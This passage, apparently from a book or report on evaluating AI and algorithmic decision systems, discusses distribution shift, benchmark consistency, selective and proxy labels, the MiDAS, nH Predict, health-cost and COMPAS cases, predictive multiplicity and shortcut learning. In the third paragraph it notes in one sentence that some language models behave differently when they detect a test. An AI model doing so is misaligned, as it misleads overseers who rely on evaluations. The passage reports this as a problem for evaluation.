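Even a large sample supports an error rate only for the kinds of cases it contains. When the cases in use differ from those in testing, which researchers call distribution shift, a system's overall error rate can change even if it performs just as well as before on each type of patient or claim. Only a tenth of the diagnostic tool's test patients were 80 or over, and the tool is less accurate for that group. In a hospital where 60% of patients are that old, its overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 85%, even if its accuracy within each age group stayed the same.

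A screen's positive predictive value also depends on the share of claims that are fraudulent. With 200 frauds among 10,000 claims, the hypothetical fraud screen had a positive predictive value of about 27%. With only 50 frauds and the same error rates, it would flag 45 of them along with about 498 honest claims, and the value would fall to 8%. A pilot in an area with unusually high fraud will therefore make a screen look better than it would elsewhere. A drop in the share of fraudulent claims may be one reason why DWP's housing benefit system did so much worse in use than in its pilot, though there are other possible causes.

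A deployer that knows how the mix of cases has changed can correct for it with arithmetic like this. The correction doesn't work when the link between the features and the truth changes, for example because fraudsters learn which claims attract attention or a new law alters who qualifies. The old error rates then no longer hold for any type of case, and the deployer can discover this only by checking new cases. A further problem is that some language models behave differently when they detect a test.

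The error rate must also come from the task the tool will be used for. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules on AI in New York's courts, under which lawyers are expected to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of each tool they use. Williams argues that lawyers cannot do this without error rates for particular legal tasks, and that comparable evidence of this kind does not exist. Software that picks out relevant documents from a fixed collection is fairly easy to assess, because testers can count how many of the relevant documents it found. Testers can also assess software that drafts documents, by grading its work on a random sample of drafting tasks. Williams holds that statistical methods do not apply to such software, because each draft is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from a known population, but the studies of legal AI that Williams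 cites do report error rates. Williams is right, however, that a lawyer cannot find a missing precedent just by reading the draft. She has to repeat the research, and she cannot tell from an average error rate which drafts need it.

### Right once and right every time

Many language models give different answers to the same question, so an overseer needs to know how consistent a model is as well as how accurate. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 sets of four, and those in each set pose the same task with different details, such as names, word order or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

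On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it had four tries at each of the four versions. The same five models averaged 86%, and the best reached 92.4%. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

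If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get 16 in a row right 61% of the time. The best models did better because their errors were clustered. Across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right on some tries.

When a system makes decisions about people, its error rate doesn't show whether the errors are spread across many people or repeated on the same few. Suppose a system reassesses 1,000 claimants every month and is wrong 3% of the time. If the errors fall at random, about 306 claimants will experience at least one in a year. If they always fall on the same people, only 30 will, but the system will be wrong about them every month. A conventional scoring model usually gives the same output for the same input, so it will usually repeat its errors on cases that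 haven't changed.

The exam also shows how hard it is to judge whether a new case resembles the tested ones. In one set on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving wrong answers on 78 of 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11 failures, although reviewers had confirmed that all four required the same reasoning. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures. A tester who picks cases that people find hard may therefore miss the ones a model fails. The shared failures are also a reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes.

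Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. Their sample is also small enough to leave some uncertainty about a perfect score. Each of the five best models solved all 136 sets at least once, but the 95% interval for that result extends down to 97.3%.

### Where the correct answers come from

Even with such simple questions, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 sets during checking, for reasons including ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. The correct answer is harder to establish for decisions about people, because an earlier decision often determines whether anyone finds it out. Courts can observe reoffending only among defendants they release, and lenders can observe default only among applicants who receive a loan (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022, *Under-reliance or misalignment?*).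 Researchers call such records selective labels.

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 past defendants, of whom courts released 600. Its predictions were right for 480 of those 600, or 80%. Nobody knows what the other 400 would have done if released, so the tool's accuracy for the whole group could be anywhere from 48%, if it was wrong about all of them, to 88%, if it was right about all of them. Judges had reasons for detaining these defendants, and some of those reasons may not appear in the data, so testers who assume that the detained defendants resembled the released ones may be wrong.

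A lender can reduce this uncertainty by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse. DWP's random checks on low-risk advance requests serve the same purpose. A court can hardly release defendants at random, so the uncertainty is likely to remain for detention decisions.

Decisions also change the outcomes used to check predictions. A social worker who investigates a family may connect it with help that prevents abuse, and the record will then show a high-risk prediction that did not come true. The pneumonia model's mistake about patients with asthma arose in the same way, because the care those patients received had improved their recorded outcomes.

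Even a complete record can measure something other than what the overseer cares about. Guerdan and colleagues point out that Allegheny County's screening tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, as a proxy for abuse and neglect. Court tools often use rearrest as a proxy for the danger a defendant poses, although police miss many crimes and make some unwarranted arrests.

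Stand-in labels can distort comparisons between a system and the people it advises. Judges sometimes release young defendants with high risk scores because they think youth reduces culpability. If police later rearrest one of them, a study that uses rearrest as ground truth will count the tool as right and the judge as wrong, even though the judge was also weighing culpability.

### Health costs as a measure of health needs

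An American health care program shows how much can depend on such a label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that hospitals use to choose patients for extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3%, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th percentile. The software did not use race as an input.

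Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

The cause was the label the developers had trained the software to predict, which was the cost of each patient's care in the following year. They assumed that patients who cost more need more help. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons including poverty,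 difficulty reaching care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Patients who receive less treatment cost less, so the software gave them lower scores than equally sick patients who received more.

An auditor who compared the software's predictions with patients' actual costs would have found little wrong, no matter how many patients the audit covered. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the software as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had a separate record of patients' health, and they could explain it because they also knew what the developers had trained the software to predict. Outside testers rarely have such a record or know what the software was trained to predict.

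To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu present the increase as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows when making a prediction.

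In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the label by training new models on the hospital's data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% selected by the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% of those selected by the model that predicted active chronic conditions. That is a large improvement, though well short of 46.5%. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, so an overseer who still used cost as ground truth would have judged the better model to be worse.

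Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, while choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%.

### What Michigan's reviews counted

When an agency has no independent record of the right answers, critics often estimate its error rate from the decisions it later reversed. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties, in many cases without staff involvement. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system was wrong 93% of the time.

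That figure came from part of the caseload. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. The reviewed cases were not a random sample. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the first review covered cases the computer had decided alone, and the agency then moved on to cases in which staff had some part.

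The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the state's final count in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. Michigan Public (2017) reports an overall reversal rate of 70%.

| Fraud findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer alone, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
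| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings in the final count | 62,784 | 70% |

If the final count of computer-only cases includes those from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining cases, and the first batch was a poor guide to them. The final count has no sampling error of this kind, because the agency examined every unappealed fraud finding from the period.

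The denominator in every row is the number of fraud findings. For cases the computer decided alone, a reversal rate of 85% implies a positive predictive value of about 15%. The reversal rate does not measure the false positive rate, because the count omits the honest claimants whom MiDAS never accused, and it contains no information about frauds the system missed.

Investigators may have helped reduce wrong findings, but the table does not establish that they cut the share in half, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and the cases they received may have been clearer from the start. A reversal rate of 44% is still poor for decisions that an investigator had handled.

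The Talent Investment Agency states that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency had a motive to play down its own mistakes. Still, fraud requires intent, so a finding of fraud without it was wrong even if the claimant owed money.

The agency's earlier notice attributes 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to the agency's practice of spreading a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, would appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the weeks when she reported no work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, so some reversals show only that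 the evidence was inadequate. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, which suggest that MiDAS also failed to import some data properly and often accused people without all the information it needed.

MiDAS still looks unacceptable, but the "93% wrong" figure combines accusations that failed for different reasons: a faulty rule, missing data or unproven intent. It also covers only the first set of cases the state reviewed.

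### The 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit

The Michigan review excluded people who had appealed, but the best-known figure about nH Predict, a tool that estimated how long elderly patients would need care, covers only people who did. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of two patients alleged that UnitedHealth used a model it knew had "a 90% error rate". Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that the plaintiffs based this figure on the share of appeals that patients won. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that the figure includes both the insurer's internal appeals and proceedings before federal administrative law judges.

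The company disputes the claim. In a reply quoted by The Hospitalist, naviHealth, the subsidiary that created the tool, said that the lawsuit has no merit and that the model was not used to make coverage determinations. The case was still open on 4 September 2026, the date of UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Potter (2026) observed in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that people on social media were still sharing the story of an AI with a 90% error rate as breaking news later that month.

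Because so few patients appeal, the success rate of appeals leaves a very wide range of possible error rates for denials as a whole. According to the health policy organisation KFF, members appealed 0.2% of denials in 2021, though this figure is general and not specific to nH Predict. If patients appealed 200 of 100,000 denials and won 180 times, the other 99,800 denials might all have been correct or all have been wrong, so the true share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

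The direction of the error is also uncertain. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high. But some of the patients most harmed by wrongful denials may be too ill to appeal. In Michigan, the figure from appeals was much lower than the figure from a full review, though the two cover different sets of decisions and so do not show how fraud findings fared on appeal. Judges hearing appeals reversed or modified 41% of the unemployment agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016, while the agency itself reversed 85% of the unappealed fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone.

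Even a wrongful denial is not necessarily an error by the model. Patients often bring new evidence to an appeal, so a reversal may reflect facts that nobody had when the insurer decided. The judge also rules on whether the insurer should pay, whereas nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care. If naviHealth is right that the tool did not decide coverage, the reversals are evidence of errors by the staff who did. But the staff had a target of keeping stays close to the tool's predictions, which suggests that the predictions influenced their decisions considerably.

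An insurer that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to examine the denials that nobody contested. Independent doctors could review a random sample of 300 from all the denials, and the margin of error on the share they judged wrongful would be less than six percentage points. Measuring the model's own accuracy would take more work, because the doctors would have to judge from each medical file how long the patient had needed care. They could not rely on the recorded length of each stay, because some patients may have left when the insurer stopped paying, which would make a prediction that was too short look correct.

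## Can a system be accurate for the wrong reasons?

If doctors reviewed enough medical files to establish how often nH Predict was right, the insurer would know the tool's error rate but not which features of a patient's case produced its predictions. Models with the same error rate may make mistakes on different people, or reach the same answers from different features. Some of those features may be bad grounds for a decision even though they predict well on the tested cases.

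### How far equally accurate models can disagree

A yes-or-no question has one correct answer. If two models answer it differently, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed the number of errors the two models make in total. Let a and b be their error rates, and let c be the share of cases that both get wrong. Then:

share of cases on which they disagree = a + b − 2c

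A case that both models get wrong counts once in a and once in b, but the models agree on it, so the formula subtracts c twice. Disagreement reaches its maximum, a + b, when c is zero.

Two models can make yes-or-no decisions about the same 10,000 people, each with a 5% error rate, and disagree about as many as 1,000 people or none. Each model is wrong about 500 people. If they are wrong about the same 500, they never disagree. If their errors are independent, they share roughly 25 errors and disagree about roughly 950 people. If they share no errors, they disagree about 1,000. An overseer who knows only the two error rates cannot tell which case applies.

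The hypothetical fraud screen flagged 490 honest claims. Another screen with the same confusion matrix might flag 490 different ones. An honest claimant could then fairly object that an equally accurate screen would not have flagged her claim.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example in which the answer in every case depends on which of four equally accurate models is used. The 100 cases have two yes-or-no features, with 25 cases for each combination, and the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. A linear model, which adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off, can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four different linear models do this, each failing on a different combination. All four have a 25% error rate, but any two of them disagree on 50 cases.

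### The same answers from different features

Two models can also agree on every tested case while using different features. Suppose that the claimants in a test set who had recently moved house were the same ones who had changed bank account. One model flags people who have moved, and another flags people who have changed account. They flag the same claims, so they have the same confusion matrix. They will differ only when someone moves and keeps the same account, or changes account without moving.

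If two models agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen claims, the rule of three implies that they probably disagree on fewer than 0.03% of similar claims. But if each claim has twenty yes-or-no features, those features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so the sample contains fewer than 1% of the possible combinations. The two models may treat the rest differently, and those combinations may become common if, for example, a new service makes it easier to change bank accounts.

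In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models can fit the same data equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. As Marx and colleagues recount, Breiman was warning researchers who interpret a model to learn about the world. If equally good models suggest different explanations, a researcher has no basis for believing the explanation from the one she happened to build. An overseer's problem is different because a deployed model has definite reasons for its outputs, regardless of how other models work. But she cannot infer those reasons from its accuracy, since models with other reasons would have scored just as well.

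### How many people does the choice of model affect?

Marx and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity for cases in which models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions. They measured it on 5,380 records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on defendants scored by COMPAS. They built their own linear models to predict rearrest from 18 features, including age, sex and previous offences, and did not test COMPAS itself. The best model was wrong about a third of the time. They then searched through all linear models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher.

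One of these models gave a different prediction from the best model for 17% of defendants. For 44% of defendants, at least one of the models disagreed with the best one. Under the formula, a single rival could have disagreed with the best model in up to 66% of cases, so the models' errors overlapped considerably. Across eight sets of criminal justice records, the share of people affected by the choice of model ranged from 4% to 53%.

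Two of the models had the same error rate and made the same prediction for every test record, but for different reasons. One gave almost no weight to being 25 or younger (0.5), while the other gave it one of its larger weights (10.3).

An auditor who retrains a model a few times may miss much of the disagreement between possible models. When Marx and colleagues built 1,100 models by varying the settings of a standard program, 10% of defendants received conflicting predictions, compared with 44% in the full search.

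Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found more agreement. They studied data from RisCanvi, a tool that prison staff in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built new scoring models from its 43 features and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. They kept 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%, even though their weights differed substantially.

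The disagreement in this test was far below the possible maximum. Two models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the rate for such models in this test, can in principle disagree on 70% of cases if their errors never overlap. Singh and Castillo extend this limit to any number of models. In a pool of 78 such models some errors must overlap, but by their formula the average pair could still disagree on up to 46% of cases.

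The Catalan results are closer to Marx and colleagues' than they first appear. The 17% figure is the disagreement between the best model and the rival that differed from it most, whereas the Catalan 9% is the average disagreement between pairs of models. The choice of model affected 44% of people in the COMPAS records and about 30% in Catalonia, where the search did not cover every possible model. Singh and Castillo also suggest that they reduced disagreement by accepting only models in which signs of danger never lowered the score and progress in rehabilitation never raised it.

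Most of the people whose predictions varied were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, because doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with their ordinary scoring model, this reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs needless detention against further crimes.

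In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead adjust the models' predictions where they conflict, then train a single interpretable model to reproduce the reconciled predictions. In their experiments, this reduced disagreement while keeping accuracy competitive. Such methods can make a decision depend less on an arbitrary choice of model, but they do not show that the agreed prediction rests on suitable features, since models with very different weights can agree.

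### Models that differ only by chance

A developer may end up with one of several competing models by chance. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights, so running the same program twice on the same data produces two different networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data. They warn that such models may behave very differently once conditions change.

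In one experiment, researchers trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch. They then trained each of the five versions further in 20 runs, producing 100 models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The models differed only in the random numbers used in training, and all had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%.

The researchers then tested whether the models relied on gender stereotypes. They used sentences that mention a profession and another person, such as "The nurse told the visitor that he was about to finish his shift", where the wording settles whom "he" means. They changed the pronoun's gender and measured how much the probability each model gave to the profession changed. They compared these changes with the share of workers in each US profession who are women. A model that ignored the link between gender and profession would show no correlation. Among the 100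 models, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Across the 100 models, accuracy was barely correlated with the measure of reliance on gender (rank correlation 0.08, 95% interval −0.13 to 0.28). For a developer who wanted a model that relied little on gender, picking the most accurate one would have been almost the same as picking one at random.

Chance differences between training runs also make it harder to compare an opaque system with a simpler one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the usual statistical test for medical imaging models and finds that more evidence is then needed to call one model better. A deployer who compares a single trained copy of each model may mistake a lucky run for a better method.

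### Shortcuts in medical imaging

A model sometimes relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Two studies of chest X-rays made the problem well known.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both and on images from Indiana. They used AUC, the same measure as for the face classifier, to score how well the network ranked X-rays with pneumonia above those without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

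| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The last row explains much of the high figure at the top. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, would reach an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

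They also tested this explanation experimentally. When they selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital, its score improved on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference between the hospitals inflated the score, though it does not show what the network used for any particular patient. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

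Early in the pandemic, many research teams built networks to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated the usual approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive images came from a public collection drawn from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images all came from NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources would separate the positives from the negatives perfectly. The network did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

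DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts. Maps of the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether these markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

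The remedy is mostly to improve the data. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases, and report that the choice of network design made little difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a data set before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The method detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public COVID-19 collection, but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

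These networks are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how accurate current products are, but shortcut learning has not disappeared. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem is not confined to COVID-19 or to particular designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy still gave the same patient different predictions. Higher-capacity models disagreed less because they were more accurate, as the formula for disagreement would suggest. That is encouraging about consistency, but larger models could also agree because they share a shortcut. It remains unclear how often the medical systems now in use rely on shortcuts.

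### Asthma and pneumonia

The predictions that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk came from an American research project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to identify the patients most likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

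The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that these patients had a higher risk without hospital care. But the rule matched the records, because patients with asthma usually received intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

A test on such records would not expose the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die after intensive care, but 25% would die if they stayed at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them matches the deaths recorded in both the training and test data. It would score worse if it ignored asthma and predicted the average risk, which was about 11% in one of the project's data sets. But if a hospital used the 5% figure to send these patients home, 20 more of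 every 100 would die.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, such as removing that feature and retraining, but they worried that the networks might contain similar errors that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might class them as low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

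Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients. They used a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which the researchers suspected was another effect of earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the original team missed the chest pain pattern because the rule-learning program produced no rule about it.

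Caruana and colleagues conclude that people should be able to read a model before hospitals rely on it. But London, who argues that tested accuracy can justify using opaque systems, holds that the model was right about asthma if its task was to predict who would die under normal care. It might even help doctors find patients for whom normal care is not enough. The mistake was to treat its output as a prediction of what would happen without hospital care, a task for which nobody had validated the model. London adds that the problem is not limited to asthma, because every patient's outcome reflects treatment. With detailed records of the care each patient received, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) also suggests that a model retrained with this information would probably show asthma raising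 the risk.

London is right that the fault lay in the data, since making the model readable would not turn records of treated patients into evidence about untreated ones. Doctors who spot the asthma weight can set it to zero or make it positive, but the records give them little help in choosing the right value. They are also likely to correct only the weights that look odd, though treatment could distort a plausible-looking weight just as much. Caruana (2017) partly agrees, remarking in a talk that using data for purposes it was not designed for will always be risky.

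But London's rule would not have revealed the danger as early or as safely. Under it, the hospitals would have tested the model in a trial of admission decisions, as the project planned to do. Such a trial could have exposed the error, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had been sent home and died. The researchers learned of the danger beforehand from the readable rule. A careful doctor might have worried about the effects of treatment without reading any model, but she would not have known for which patients the effect was large enough to reverse the prediction.

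Caruana and colleagues' argument is also weak where they write that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the asthma rule too, because nobody had observed this inside the networks. Accurate models can use different features, so a readable model cannot prove what an opaque one has learned. The inference is plausible here because every readable model they describe picked up the same pattern. It is safer to conclude that a readable model can expose dangerous patterns in the data, and that developers of an opaque model should assume it may have learned them.

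### What better tests can catch

Overseers can find many of these problems without looking inside the model. The easiest step is to report results separately for each site and group. In Zech and colleagues' study, this alone would have shown that the network never reached 0.931 within either hospital.

Tests under new conditions can reveal differences between models that ordinary tests miss. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Passing such a test is therefore evidence about the copy tested. A hospital that retrains its network should test the new version again, even if the program and the data are unchanged.

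An overseer can also check how much each person's result depends on arbitrary choices in training. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes retraining a model many times on resampled data, with different settings and random seeds, then counting the conflicting predictions among the accurate versions. The method identifies people whose cases deserve a closer look, but it requires the training data and a lot of computing power, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot use it.

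All these tests depend on finding cases in which good and bad reasons lead to different outputs, and a new hospital's data may not include any. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from both familiar and new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in the same way at both, a network can use it as a shortcut and still pass. The pneumonia model would have passed a test at any hospital that gave patients with asthma the same intensive care, and its predictions would have been accurate even when patients with asthma were checked separately. A paired test that added asthma to a patient's record could have exposed the pattern, but only if someone had thought to try it.

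If two models pass every test an overseer can devise, she cannot tell from the results which features either one uses. This may matter little if she cares only about performance and conditions stay much the same, but it matters a great deal if she has to rule out a forbidden ground such as race, because a model that relies on race can have the same error rate as one that does not.

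## Do unequal error rates show that a system discriminates?

An overseer who suspects that a system relies on race usually begins by comparing how often it selects members of each racial group, or how often it is wrong about them. Neither comparison requires her to look inside the model.

American regulators compared selection rates long before employers used machine learning. In 1978, federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover the tests and other methods that employers use to choose staff. A procedure has adverse impact if it selects one group at a substantially lower rate, and under a heading in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), such a procedure "constitutes discrimination unless justified". An employer whose test passes Black applicants at a much lower rate may therefore have to show that the test is relevant to the job, even if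 nobody meant to exclude them.

In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army studied 532 men in a work-release programme and found that a common criminal justice risk tool had wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of White men. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes this study and applies the same method to COMPAS, the tool that scored Eric Loomis.

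In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) suggests several reasons why such comparisons became the main way to criticise automated decisions. Bias is easier to measure in one central system than in the scattered decisions of many officials. Discrimination also provokes a stronger moral reaction than, say, the lack of a proper appeal, and lawyers could apply existing law to it.

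### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two people arrested for small thefts in Florida. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old White man, had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later, Borden faced no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

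The story illustrates both kinds of error, but it cannot show that race explains the difference in scores, because Borden was also 23 years younger. In ProPublica's own analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, with race, sex and criminal history held constant.

The statistical evidence came from Broward County, where courts used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. It counted a defendant as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. It treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

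| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Scored 5 or more | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White ones. Among those who were rearrested, it had failed to flag White defendants far more often than Black ones. Angwin and colleagues concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

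Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this standard predictive parity, which means that the positive predictive value is the same for both groups. COMPAS came close, with values of 63% and 59%. Other researchers defended the tool by a related standard, calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same chance of reoffending in both groups. COMPAS roughly met that standard too.

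ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correct figures from the same table. ProPublica started with people who did not reoffend and counted how many of them COMPAS had flagged. Northpointe started with people COMPAS had flagged and counted how many of them reoffended. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about ProPublica's figure, because it is the chance that the tool will wrongly flag her. A judge looking at a high score doesn't yet know whether the defendant will reoffend, and needs Northpointe's figure to decide how seriously to take the score.

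Raising the cut-off above 5, which some critics considered too low, did not remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high-risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be falsely rated high-risk. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs.

### Why the rates could not all be equal

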